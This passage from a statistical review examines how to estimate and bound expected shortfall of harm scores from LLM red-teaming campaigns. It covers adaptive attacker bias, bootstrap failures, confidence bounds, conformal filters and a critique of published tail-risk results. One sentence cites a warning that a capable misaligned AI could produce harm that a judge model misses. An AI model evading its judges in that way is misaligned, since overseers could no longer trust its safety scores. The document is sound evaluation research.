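Their smallest example has two options and three trials. The player tries each option once, then uses the third trial on the one that did better, or on option 1 if they tie. If both options are attack types that cause harm 1% of the time, the average estimate for type 2 is only 0.51%. Type 2 gets a second attempt only if its first output is harmful, and the second output is usually harmless, which cuts its estimated rate from 100% to 50%. If the first output is harmless, type 2 gets no second attempt, so its estimate stays at 0.

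Shin and colleagues give a formula that covers both stopping and favouring:

bias of the sample mean = −Cov(sample mean, number of attempts) / expected number of attempts

When a team favours what worked, attack types with high averages get more attempts, so the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. When a team stops at the first harm, high estimates come from short campaigns, so the covariance is negative. In the 1% example, it is 1 − 0.0465 × 100, or −3.65. Dividing by 100 attempts and reversing the sign gives an upward bias of 3.65 percentage points.

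The sample mean can be biased in either direction when a campaign favours options that have done well, and uses its results to decide when to stop and which option to report. Shin and colleagues call the title of the paper by Nie and colleagues misleading for practitioners because the paper's theorem applies only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. They prove that lil'UCB, a common algorithm for finding the best option, reports an option whose sample mean is too high on average.

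Both papers analyse means, but with a fixed threshold the minimum formula for ES is also a mean, so favouring successful attacks should also lower the estimated ES of each attack type. This would add to the plug-in estimate's usual downward bias.

### Why resampling misses the problem

The ordinary bootstrap resamples the scores but does not repeat the decisions based on them. Suppose an attack type scores 10 on 5% of outputs and 0 on the rest, so its 10% ES is 5. A team tries it 20 times and abandons it if every output scores 0. Otherwise, it makes 80 more attempts.

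| | 100 attempts, fixed in advance | 20 attempts, then 80 more if any scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the 10% ES (true value 5) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Coverage of the 95% percentile interval | 96% | 63% |

The team abandons the attack in 36% of campaigns. In those campaigns, every resample consists of 20 zeros, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. In the other campaigns, every resample has 100 attempts, even if the redrawn scores would have led the team to give up after 20. Making 8,000 further attempts instead of 80 would not raise coverage above 64%, because the intervals from abandoned campaigns would still miss the true value.

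The normal approximation can also fail in large samples. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) studies the difference between the sample means of two options when the player learns between batches of trials. This difference is normal in the limit if one option is better, because common learning rules eventually choose that option at a predictable rate. If the options are equally good, the share of trials each receives stays unpredictable. One campaign may by chance give most of its trials to the first option and another to the second, so the limit is not normal.

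Exact ties are rare, but near-ties, such as a red team's attack types of similar strength, cause similar problems. In simulations with 25 batches, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time when the difference between the options was small compared with the noise. They show that at any batch size, some non-zero difference makes the normal approximation poor. They also note that bootstrap methods rely on the same uniform convergence that fails here.

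In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulated campaigns of up to 100,000 trials with three options. When the options had equal or similar values, ordinary intervals around the sample mean contained the true value far less often than they should have. The bias was largest for an option slightly worse than the best, because the learning rule usually tried it for a while and then dropped it. The rule dropped a much worse option so quickly that most of that option's trials came from the early, less adaptive part of the campaign.

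### Weighting by the probability of each choice

If the team knows the probability e with which it chose the attack type for each attempt, it can weight that attempt by 1/e. This removes the bias in the mean, but the error may still not be normally distributed. If an attack type happens to do badly early on, the search chooses it less often, so its later attempts get very large weights and the estimate is imprecise. The estimate is much more precise if the type happens to do well early on, so the overall error is a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one.

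Hadad and colleagues correct this with a second set of weights, chosen so that the total variance no longer depends on how the search went. In the simplest version, the second weight is proportional to √e, where e is the probability of choosing an attack type, so the combined weight is proportional to 1/√e. If e falls from 50% to 0.5%, the weight 1/e rises a hundredfold but the combined weight rises only tenfold. In their simulations, intervals based on these weights had roughly correct coverage.

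The method requires the team to log every probability and to fix the length of the campaign in advance. No probability may be zero or shrink too fast. Each attack type must also keep the same distribution of scores throughout, so the method does not cover attackers who improve their prompts within a type.

In the simulations, the lowest permitted probability at trial t was t^(−0.7)/3. In a campaign of 100 attempts, an attack type kept at this minimum throughout would get only three or four attempts. The method can account for how the search chose its attacks, but it can't make up for how little of the tail the team sampled.

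Other simulations give a better idea of the coverage to expect:

- *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) found coverage of 93% to 95% for nominal 95% intervals when the choice probabilities stayed well above zero. A rule whose minimum probability shrank over time had slightly too little coverage in two of the five test environments.
- *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019) computed 2,400 intervals from 40 datasets and put the coverage of normal 95% intervals between 90.0% and 92.3%. Empirical likelihood averaged 97.5%.
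- *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) considers choices that also depend on context, as when an attacker picks a method to suit the harmful request. In experiments on 57 datasets, earlier methods failed to give correct coverage and its own corrected estimator succeeded.

These figures are for average rewards. A 5% ES depends on far fewer attempts, so its coverage could easily be worse. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) extends adaptive weights to estimates that minimise or maximise an average over the data. The minimum formula for ES has this form, so the method may suit it, although the formula's kinks on a rating scale would still be a problem.

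Learning is easier to account for when it happens in batches. Zhang and colleagues compute the difference between two options separately in each batch, divide it by that batch's standard error, and combine the results. This works because the team fixes the choice probabilities before each batch begins. With up to about 300 trials, the method controlled false positives better than adaptive weights. However, each batch had only 25 trials. The worst 5% of 25 attempts is little more than one attempt, so estimating ES batch by batch would need much larger batches.

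Resampling can also account for how the search made its choices. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) tests resampling schemes designed for adaptive assignment. In its simulations, intervals for the difference between two options showed no sign of undercoverage. Like the weighting methods, this approach suits a search that follows an explicit rule.

An automated attacker can follow such a rule and log its probabilities, but it has to choose partly at random. If it always picks the attack type that looks best, every other type has a probability of zero, and no weight can correct for that. Human attackers can't state the probability that they would have tried something else, so a coordinator could draw the attack type at random, giving the attacker's favourite an 80% chance and dividing the rest among the others, and let the attacker write the prompt. The weights would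 then correct for the choice of type, but not for how the attacker's prompts improve with practice.

### Estimating the whole distribution of scores

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) uses logged choice probabilities to estimate the whole distribution of scores that a different way of choosing would produce. It gives an importance weight to each whole sequence of choices, such as a conversation, and calculates ES from the weighted distribution.

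They also put a confidence band around the distribution. For severity scores, the upper limit for ES comes from the distribution within the band that puts the most probability on high scores, and the lower limit comes from the one that puts the least there. If the band contains the true distribution, the limits contain the true ES, even though the plug-in estimate is biased. A BCa bootstrap gave much narrower intervals in their experiments, but without guaranteed coverage.

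The guarantee assumes that the sequences are independent, although the probabilities may differ from one sequence to the next. An attacker who uses what one conversation revealed to plan another breaks this assumption. Learning within a conversation is allowed, but long conversations reduce the effective sample size. If the squared ratio of probabilities averages 1.5 at each turn, independently of the other turns, its average over ten turns is about 58. A hundred such conversations then provide about as much information as two drawn directly from the target. A developer who patches a model during a campaign could also make the bounds fail. In one experiment, bounds that ignored a change over time did not contain the later distribution.

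Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, show that if scores run from 0 to D and the estimated distribution is never off by more than ε, the error in ES is at most Dε/alpha. On a 0-to-10 scale with alpha at 5%, this bound is 200ε, so an accuracy of one point requires ε = 0.005. Even with independent attempts and no weights, the standard inequality guarantees this accuracy with 95% confidence only after about 74,000 attempts. With 100 attempts, the confidence band around the distribution is so wide that the upper limit for ES is always 10.

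Huang and colleagues assume that the data were collected under a single fixed rule. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) removes this restriction. It gives confidence bands for the whole distribution that remain valid when the rule changes in response to earlier data and the team checks its results continuously.

When a language model writes the attacks, long prompts make the weights as hard to control as long outputs do. Randomising over a short list of attack types is more practical than randomising over all possible wordings.

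### Sampling again after the search

A team can avoid weights by separating the search from the measurement. The attackers explore however they like. The team then fixes a list of prompts or templates, their shares and the number of attempts, and collects a new sample without changing the plan. Only the new scores enter the estimate, so the methods for independent or clustered attempts apply again. This also removes the bias from choosing the worst-looking attack type, because the estimate leaves out the chance high scores that led to its selection.

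This works with both kinds of attacker, since a program can resend prompts that people wrote. It is harder with conversations, because a fixed script can't react to each reply as a good human attacker does. The team could write rules for how to respond, or let the attackers continue but forbid them to share or use what they learn, which is difficult to enforce.

A fresh sample covers only the attacks on the list. If the search missed a weakness, the new sample will probably miss it too, and the interval won't reflect that. Suppose one search in five finds a prompt that produces scores of 10 and the others find nothing. Four teams in five would then report a narrow interval around a low ES, and each interval could be valid for the list that team used.

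### Repeating the whole campaign

To measure how much the search varies, a team has to repeat it. Each campaign uses the same instructions, budget and stopping rule, but no knowledge from earlier campaigns, and produces one number, such as its highest score. These numbers are independent observations even though the attempts within a campaign are not. An ordinary confidence interval across campaigns therefore accounts for how attackers favour some attacks, refine them and decide when to stop, without the team having to log any probabilities.

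The team still has to choose carefully which number to record for each campaign. If every campaign stops at its first harm and reports 1/N, where N is its number of attempts, averaging more campaigns gives an increasingly precise estimate of 4.65%. This is the correct average of the reported values, but it is not the rate of harm per attempt. When attackers learn from earlier attempts, the highest score within a fixed budget or the number of attempts before the first harm is easier to interpret.

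Estimating the tail by repeating whole campaigns also takes many attempts. Twenty campaigns of 100 attempts each use 2,000 attempts but give only 20 observations, and the worst 5% of those is a single campaign. With 20 observations, the average of the campaigns' highest scores may be reasonably precise, but an ES across campaigns would hardly be.

Model attackers make it feasible to run several independent campaigns, because a team can erase their memory, change the random seed and run them again. These campaigns still share one attacker model's habits, so a team learns little from them about what a different attacker would find. People can't forget what they learned, so each human campaign needs new attackers who haven't spoken to the previous ones. Most teams could probably run only a few human campaigns.

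*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) proposes a less demanding substitute. It builds a simulator from data collected under a known adaptive rule, runs the whole rule on the simulator, and widens the interval to allow for the simulator's errors. The interval is for the average reward of the entire learning process. In the paper's experiments, intervals designed for independent data often had far too little coverage, while the simulation-based ones remained valid. A red team could use the same idea for an automated attacker, but if the campaign never produced a 10, the simulator would be built without direct evidence of how often one would occur.

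## Which intervals hold at every sample size?

The bootstrap, the normal approximation and adaptive weights become accurate as the number of attempts grows, but a team can't tell from its scores whether 100 attempts are enough. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, set a stricter standard for the mean, requiring a 95% interval to contain the true value at least 95% of the time for every distribution and sample size. Some intervals for ES also meet this standard, but their upper limit depends on knowing how bad an output can be.

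### Without a cap there is no upper limit

Suppose a team measures harm in dollars, and 100 independent attempts cause no loss. A system that loses x dollars on one output in 10,000, and nothing on the rest, produces such a sample 99% of the time. Its mean loss is x/10,000, or $100,000 if x is a billion. A valid 95% upper limit for the mean must therefore be at least $100,000 when all 100 attempts cause no loss. The same argument works for any larger x, so no finite limit is valid.

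*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved a general theorem of this kind for any family of distributions that includes every possible mean and every mixture of its members. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that an interval that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the family must also contain every other number at least 95% of the time. The theorem still holds if the team decides after each attempt whether to continue, whatever rule it uses to decide.

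ES has the same problem because it is never below the mean, so any valid upper limit for ES is also a valid upper limit for the mean. In the example, the 5% ES is x/500, or $2 million when x is $1 billion.

Quantiles don't have this problem, because a loss on one output in 10,000 cannot move the 95% quantile, however large the loss is. The second-highest of 100 independent scores is a valid 95% upper limit for the 95% quantile, whatever the distribution. It falls below the quantile only if at least 99 of the 100 scores do, which has a probability of at most 3.7%. For the 100 attempts in earlier sections, this limit is 8.

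This is compatible with the theorems that the bootstrap is consistent for ES, which describe one fixed distribution as n grows. The n at which the interval becomes accurate can be arbitrarily large for some distributions. Assuming a finite variance doesn't solve the problem, because the system in the example has one. The team needs a number, such as a maximum loss or a known rate at which large losses become rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives a bound for losses without a maximum by assuming that their tail is sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, meaning the chance of a loss above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. This rules out the power-law tails common in insurance, and the team can't check the assumption with a sample of 100.

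### One hundred harmless outputs

A severity scale that ends at 10 makes an upper limit on expected shortfall (ES) possible. If all 100 attempts score 0, the bootstrap interval for ES runs from 0 to 0.

If all 100 sampled outputs score 0, a valid 95% upper limit on the 5% ES must be at least 5.9. A system that scores 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise produces 100 zeros with probability (1 − p)^100. This probability is 5% when p is 2.95%, which gives a 5% ES of 10 × 0.0295/0.05, or 5.9. If the limit were lower, a system of this kind with an ES between the limit and 5.9 would produce 100 zeros more than 5% of the time, and the limit would be too low each time.

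The team can achieve an upper limit of exactly 5.9 for ES by counting the attempts that scored above 0, calculating an upper limit for the probability of such an output, and assuming that all such outputs would score 10. The standard method for the probability is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is valid at any sample size because it uses the binomial distribution directly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-sided version, in which the upper limit after n harmless outputs is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), where δ is the permitted error rate. At δ = 5% and n = 100 this is 3.6%, which would raise the limit for ES to 7.2. The limit of 5.9 is one-sided, so it uses δ instead of δ/2.

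When all n outputs score 0 and n is large, the one-sided limit for expected shortfall is roughly 600/n. Lowering the limit to 1 takes 598 attempts that all score 0.

*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a system that computes Clopper-Pearson limits on the rate of catastrophic conversations. It links related prompts in a graph and samples conversations from the graph in several ways, including one that adapts to the model's earlier replies. A ChatGPT-based judge labels each outcome as catastrophic or not. In one cybercrime setting, the lower limit for DeepSeek-R1's catastrophic rate was above 70%. The limits cover only how often the judge labels conversations from a stated population as catastrophic, not how severe the outcomes are.

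### A lower bound without sampling error

After 100 severity scores of zero, the lower limit for ES is 0. Nazeri and colleagues found a way to prove that the probability of harm is above zero even when sampling finds no harm. They search for harmful outputs and add up their probabilities. These probabilities are exact because, for a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The true probability of harm can't be lower than the total, because any harmful outputs the search missed would only add to it. The bound therefore has no sampling error, although it still depends on the judge being right.

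For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the search found harmful outputs with a total probability of about 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found none, and its Clopper-Pearson upper limit was 10%. The range between these two figures is very wide. A search of this kind can't easily produce a useful upper bound, because it would have to show that nearly all of the model's possible outputs are harmless.

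Even if every harmful output the method found would score 10, a probability of 1.3 in a million guarantees only that the 5% ES for that prompt is at least 0.00026. The method is better suited to proving that a harmful output exists than to measuring tail severity. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities and internal calculations, and it covers one prompt at a time.

### An upper limit from a confidence band

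When a sample contains a mix of scores, a team can get limits for ES from a confidence band for the whole distribution, as Chandak and colleagues did for logged choices. For independent attempts, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides such a band. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample's share of scores at or below s exceeds the true share by at most

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

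for every s at once. This one-sided version requires δ to be at most one half. Ties make the band more cautious but don't invalidate it.

To get the upper limit for ES, the team changes the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction ε of the sample to 10, the worst case the band allows, and computes the ES of the altered sample. For the lower limit, the team changes the scores of the highest-scoring fraction ε to 0 instead. The table gives both limits for samples with the same shares of each score as the 100 attempts, so the plug-in estimate is always 7.2.

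| Attempts | ε at δ = 5% | 95% lower limit for 5% ES | 95% upper limit for 5% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 5.8 | 8.4 |

The upper limit can't fall below 10 until ε is smaller than the tail fraction, which takes about 600 attempts. With 10,000 attempts, extra 10s fill only about a quarter of the tail in the worst case.

The DKW band is much wider than necessary in the tail because it has the same width everywhere, and that width has to cover the middle of the distribution, where sampled shares vary most. For a sample of 1,000 zeros, the band gives an upper limit of 7.7 for ES, while the Clopper-Pearson method gives 0.6.

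Counting doesn't always help, though. One of the 100 attempts scored 10, so the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the probability of a 10 is 4.66%. If the rest of the worst 5% scored 9, the next-highest score on the scale, ES would be 9.9, compared with the bootstrap's upper limit of 9.2. The limit of 9.9 is valid if the team decided to count only 10s before seeing the scores. A team that tries several cutoffs and reports the lowest limit has to divide the 5% error rate among those cutoffs.

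### Tighter bounds

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived the limits in the table, which are weighted sums of the sorted scores. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) interprets them more simply as the ES of a worst-case distribution. The main earlier bounds came from Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. Thomas and Learned-Miller prove that their lower limit is always tighter than Brown's, and find that their upper limit is significantly tighter in most of their experiments. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls their bounds the state of the art.

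Neither upper limit is always better. The margin that Thomas and Learned-Miller add to the estimate grows in proportion to 1/alpha, while Brown's grows in proportion to 1/√alpha. Reducing alpha from 5% to 1% multiplies the first by about five and the second by about 2.2, which favours Brown's limit for very small tails. However, Brown's limit requires scores that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply directly to a rating scale. A team could meet this requirement by adding a tiny random number to each score, which would barely change the ES.

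The original paper by Thomas and Learned-Miller stated that their upper limit did not depend on the maximum possible score. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* after a reader pointed out the mistake. The upper limit depends on the maximum possible score but not the minimum. The original claim also contradicts the impossibility result, which rules out any valid upper limit that does not depend on the maximum.

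Sign conventions have caused another mistake. Brown's two inequalities swap roles when higher scores are better. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) reports that an earlier algorithm applied the version for losses to rewards. The algorithm's margin therefore grew too slowly as alpha fell, and the resulting performance guarantee contradicted a proven limit.

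By the minimum formula, ES can't exceed the formula's value at any threshold c that the team fixes in advance. That value is a mean, so a valid upper limit for it is also valid for ES. With c = 0 and a sample of 100 zeros, a good limit for the mean again gives 5.9. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) reduces ES to a problem about means in a different way. The bound's margin shrinks when the sample's ES is small, which should suit systems that are rarely harmful.

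### Adjusting a filter until the limit is low enough

A developer may care less about estimating tail severity than about keeping it below a target. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this with a filter. Conformal methods use labelled data to set a cutoff that keeps some error below a chosen level. Here an automated judge scores each response cheaply, the filter rejects responses above a cutoff, and a smaller set of human labels determines where the cutoff should be. The procedure has four steps:

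1. Draw prompts independently from the target population, generate several responses to each, and collect human scores for all of them.
2. For each possible cutoff, find the worst human score among the responses to each prompt that pass the filter. If none passes, the model declines to answer, and the score is 0.
3. Compute the plug-in ES, or another weighted average of quantiles, from these worst scores, and add a margin for sampling error.
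4. Choose the highest cutoff for which this upper limit meets the target, provided that it also does so at every lower cutoff.

The guarantee holds even if the automated judge is very inaccurate, because the human scores determine whether a cutoff is acceptable. An inaccurate judge just makes the filter reject more harmless responses.

The paper's introduction claims finite-sample guarantees, but the main version of the guarantee relies on the normal approximation for L-estimators. The theorem shows that the probability of meeting the target approaches at least 1 − δ as the number of prompts grows. For a sample of 100 zeros, the estimated standard error is 0, so the upper limit is also 0, as with the bootstrap. The theorem also assumes that scores are bounded and have a continuous distribution. Refusals violate the continuity assumption because they all score zero, but these ties are harmless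 if the zeros lie well below the tail.

Two other versions are valid at every sample size. One uses the DKW band, and the other uses the Berk-Jones band, which is narrower in the tails. Both hold for every weight function at once, so they are usually more conservative than a limit for one chosen measure needs to be.

Chen and colleagues tested all three versions on 10,000 prompts from a toxicity benchmark, with up to 32 responses per prompt from Llama 2 7B and tail fractions of 50%, 25% and 10%. They chose the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and checked it on the rest. All three versions kept ES below the target. The normal approximation came closest to the target, so it needed fewer responses before one passed the filter, and its advantage grew as the tail fraction shrank. With 6,000 calibration prompts, a 10% tail and a maximum score of 1, the DKW version's upper limit would be about 0.18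 even if every score were 0, which is above the lowest target they tested, 0.15.

This is good evidence for the normal approximation when the tail contains about 600 scores, but not when it contains five. The experiment also used the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human raters, and a version of Detoxify retrained on biased data as the automated judge. The guarantee applies only to prompts from the same population as the calibration prompts, so attackers who change their methods could push ES above the target.

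### Control when the data keep changing

The same four researchers later removed the assumption of a fixed population in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts the filter after every output. The guarantee covers any sequence of bounded losses, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the current cutoff.

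The method applies the minimum formula one output at a time. Before each output, it chooses a filter cutoff and a trial threshold c. Afterwards, it uses the observed severity X to compute c + max(X − c, 0)/alpha. The filter becomes stricter if the result is above the target and more lenient if it is below. The method also adjusts c towards the threshold that would have given the lowest average so far. If c performs almost as well as the best fixed threshold, the average of the computed values is close to the ES of the outputs released so far, so keeping that average near the target also controls the ES.

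The ES of T outputs is at most the target plus C/√T, where C is a constant that can be large. For a 5% tail on a scale from 0 to 10, the terms in the proof imply a margin of about 1,140/√T, so guaranteeing an ES no more than one point above the target would take about 1.3 million outputs. For the 15% tail in the main experiment, it would take about 23,000.

The method did much better in experiments than this worst case. Chen and colleagues tested it on toxic responses from Llama 3.2 3B, with a target ES of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The realised ES stayed close to the target when the responses came from a stable distribution, when they gradually became more toxic, and when their toxicity also rose and fell abruptly. A fixed cutoff from their earlier method kept ES well below the target, so it blocked more than necessary. The experiments therefore show that an adaptive filter can be less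 restrictive than a fixed one, but they don't include a case where a fixed filter became dangerous.

Controlling ES is a different task from estimating it. A filter that blocks everything keeps ES at 0, however harmful the model would be without the filter. The online guarantee covers the outputs already released and doesn't limit the severity of the next one. It also requires a severity score after every output. To estimate how harmful a model is under a stated attack, a red team still needs a sample from that attack and a confidence limit.

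### Checking the results as they arrive

A 95% limit that is valid at every sample size fixed in advance may not be valid if a team keeps checking it and stops when the result looks good. Suppose a system scores 10 on 2.95% of outputs and 0 on the rest, so its true ES is 5.9. A team wants to report that ES is below 5.9. It stops after 100 attempts if it has found no harm, after 159 if it has found at most one harmful output, or after 212 if it has found at most two. Each check alone would wrongly pass the system no more than 5% of the time. Together they pass it 9.3% of the time, and further checks would raise this figure.

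A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a new interval after every attempt, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the target. The team can therefore stop whenever it likes.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against the claim that the probability of harm is at least p. The gambler starts with $1 and bets 90% of their current money on each output being harmless. Each dollar bet wins p/(1 − p) dollars if the output is harmless and is lost otherwise, so the bet is fair if the probability of harm is exactly p and unfavorable if it is higher. If the claim is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The team can therefore reject the claim if the gambler reaches $20, even if it has checked the results after every output.

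After 100 harmless outputs, this game rejects every p above about 3.3%, which gives an upper limit of 6.5 for the 5% ES. The limit for a sample size fixed in advance was 5.9, so being free to stop at any time raises the limit by only 0.6 here. Betting all the money each time would also give 5.9, but the first harmful output would leave the gambler with nothing. Betting 90% leaves a tenth of the money after a harmful output, and at p = 3.3% the gambler needs about 77 harmless outputs to win back the loss.

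For graded scores, the gambler can bet on the average excess over a fixed threshold c, and the minimum formula turns the resulting limit on that average into an upper limit on ES. The bands in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* give limits on ES in the same way as the DKW band.

With a confidence sequence, the team can use the results to decide when to stop, but the attempts must still come from the target distribution. If attackers choose new attacks based on earlier results, the probability of harm can change from one attempt to the next. Unless the team corrects for these changes with adaptive weights, reaching $20 is evidence only that the probability was below p on at least some attempts.

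## How well do published tail estimates for language models stand up?

A confidence limit accounts only for sampling error, even if it is valid at every sample size. A published tail estimate also depends on what the scores mean, who assigned them and how the analyst combined them.

### Do harm scores support averaging?

ES treats the steps on a severity scale as equal, but rating categories only give an order. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), for example, uses a scale for how likely advice is to harm a particular user, running from 1 ("Negligible") through 4 ("Moderate") to 7 ("Virtually Certain").

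Suppose two models each make 100 attempts on a seven-point severity scale.

| | Five worst scores | 5% ES | 5% ES if the top category counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Model B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

B looks worse with the original labels. An evaluator who thinks the top category is far worse than the others might number it 10 instead of 7. A would then look worse, even though the order of the categories and the judges' assessment of each output are the same. The ranking reverses once the top label exceeds 9.

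Some rankings stay the same under any labels that keep the order. If one model's worst score is at least as high as the other's, and the same is true of their second-worst scores and so on through the tail, the first model's ES can't be lower. In the example, A has the higher worst score but B has the higher score at the other four positions, so the ranking depends on the labels.

Many evaluations use a classifier's output between 0 and 1 instead of a rating. This score usually reflects how confident the classifier is that a text is harmful, not how severe the harm is, so a classifier can be 99% sure that a response is mildly offensive. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) scores responses to 700 harmful prompts by the highest probability that a moderation classifier gives to any harm category, and reports quantiles up to 99%. Only about seven responses score above the 99% quantile, and their scores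 don't measure how much damage they could do. Chen and colleagues add that the meaning of a score depends on context, since a toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

### Caps and judge errors

Besides producing false heavy tails, a cap on the score can make ES nearly insensitive to differences among the worst outputs, because they all score close to the maximum. Zhou prints three completions that the classifier Detoxify scored between 0.995 and 0.998. One is a fictional threat of murder, another is a rant about a football club, and the third quotes an argument between passengers.

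Taking logarithms spreads such scores out but can't recover the missing information. On the scale −log(1 − s), the rant scores 5.3 and the quoted argument 6.1. That gap of 0.8 is larger than the gap on the same scale between raw scores of 0 and 0.5, although nothing suggests that the quoted argument is much more harmful than the rant.

Judge error can inflate ES, because the highest scores tend to be those where the judge erred upwards. Suppose every output has a true severity of 4 and the judge's errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is correct, but the 5% ES is 6.1 instead of 4. If another model has the same true severity but its answers are easier to assess, and the judge's errors are half as large, its ES is 5.0 and it looks about a point safer.

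The minimum formula shows that this bias is always upward when errors average zero at every true severity. Because max(X − c, 0) is convex in X, such errors can raise its average at any threshold c but never lower it, so the minimum over c can't fall either. More attempts don't remove the bias. In the first example, averaging three judges with independent errors would reduce it from 2.1 points to 1.2.

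A model judge's errors can hide severe harm if they don't average to zero. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that such a judge fails to detect.

### Eleven models on a log scale

Abhishek and colleagues provide a good test case because they report ES with confidence intervals and print many intermediate results. Their framework, SHARP, sends the same 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and takes one answer to each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judge every answer without being told which model wrote it. The calculation has five steps:

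1. Convert each rating x from 1 to 10 into (x − 1)/9. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes equal steps.
2. Combine each judge's ratings into four scores from 0 to 1, for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (whether the answer is factually sound and handles uncertainty well).
3. Merge the three judges' scores with a formula that falls between their average and their maximum. Scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.60, compared with an average of 0.40.
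4. Combine the four merged scores into H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄), and convert H into a log-risk, L = −log(1 − H).
5. Average L over the worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean log-risk | 5% ES of log-risk (95% interval) | 5% ES of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 0.965 |
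| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 (3.48–4.27) | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 (3.34–4.67) | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) | 0.984 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) | 0.994 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 (5.28–6.88) | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 (6.65–9.33) | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 0.998 |

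The choice of scale affects how far apart the models appear and how they rank. Llama 3.1 405B's expected shortfall (ES) is five times Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the log scale but only 29% higher on the H scale. Qwen3 has a higher ES than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the log scale but a lower one on the H scale.

Abhishek and colleagues prefer the log scale because H values cluster near 1. But they describe both H and L as meaningful only for ordering outputs. Order alone doesn't justify averaging them, let alone the statement that some models have more than three times the worst-case harm of another.

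The log scale gives near-certain harm very large weight. The formula adds a constant of one in a million inside the logarithm to avoid taking the log of zero. If all three judges' bias scores for an answer reach the cap of 1, the bias part of the log-risk is 13.8, which depends entirely on this constant. A constant of one in a thousand would halve it. One such answer adds about 0.3 to a model's ES. Abhishek and colleagues don't report how often this happens or how the results change with the constant.

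The combination step can also count one harm several times. If the judges score a single prejudiced statement 0.8 on each of bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, its log-risk is 6.4, compared with 1.6 if they score it 0.8 on bias alone. The four scores are strongly correlated, with averages between 0.64 and 0.89 depending on the model. Among each model's worst 5% of prompts, the correlations fall to between 0.01 and 0.48, which Abhishek and colleagues take as support for treating the dimensions as roughly independent in the tail. This is weak evidence, because selecting prompts for a high total lowers the correlations between its parts. A prompt with a modest bias score can enter the tail only if its other scores are high.

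### Does the tail change the ranking?

Abhishek and colleagues write in their abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but their expected shortfall (ES) results contain no such pair. Whenever one model's ES is more than twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. They also write that ES separates the models more than the mean does. This is true of the absolute differences, but the highest mean is nearly 14 times the lowest, while the highest ES is five times the lowest.

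The mean and expected shortfall (ES) rank the models almost identically. The paper presents GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek Chat as a "decision flip" to illustrate how the two measures can disagree, but these models rank seventh and eighth by both. The 95% interval for the difference in their ES runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so the data don't establish which has the worse tail.

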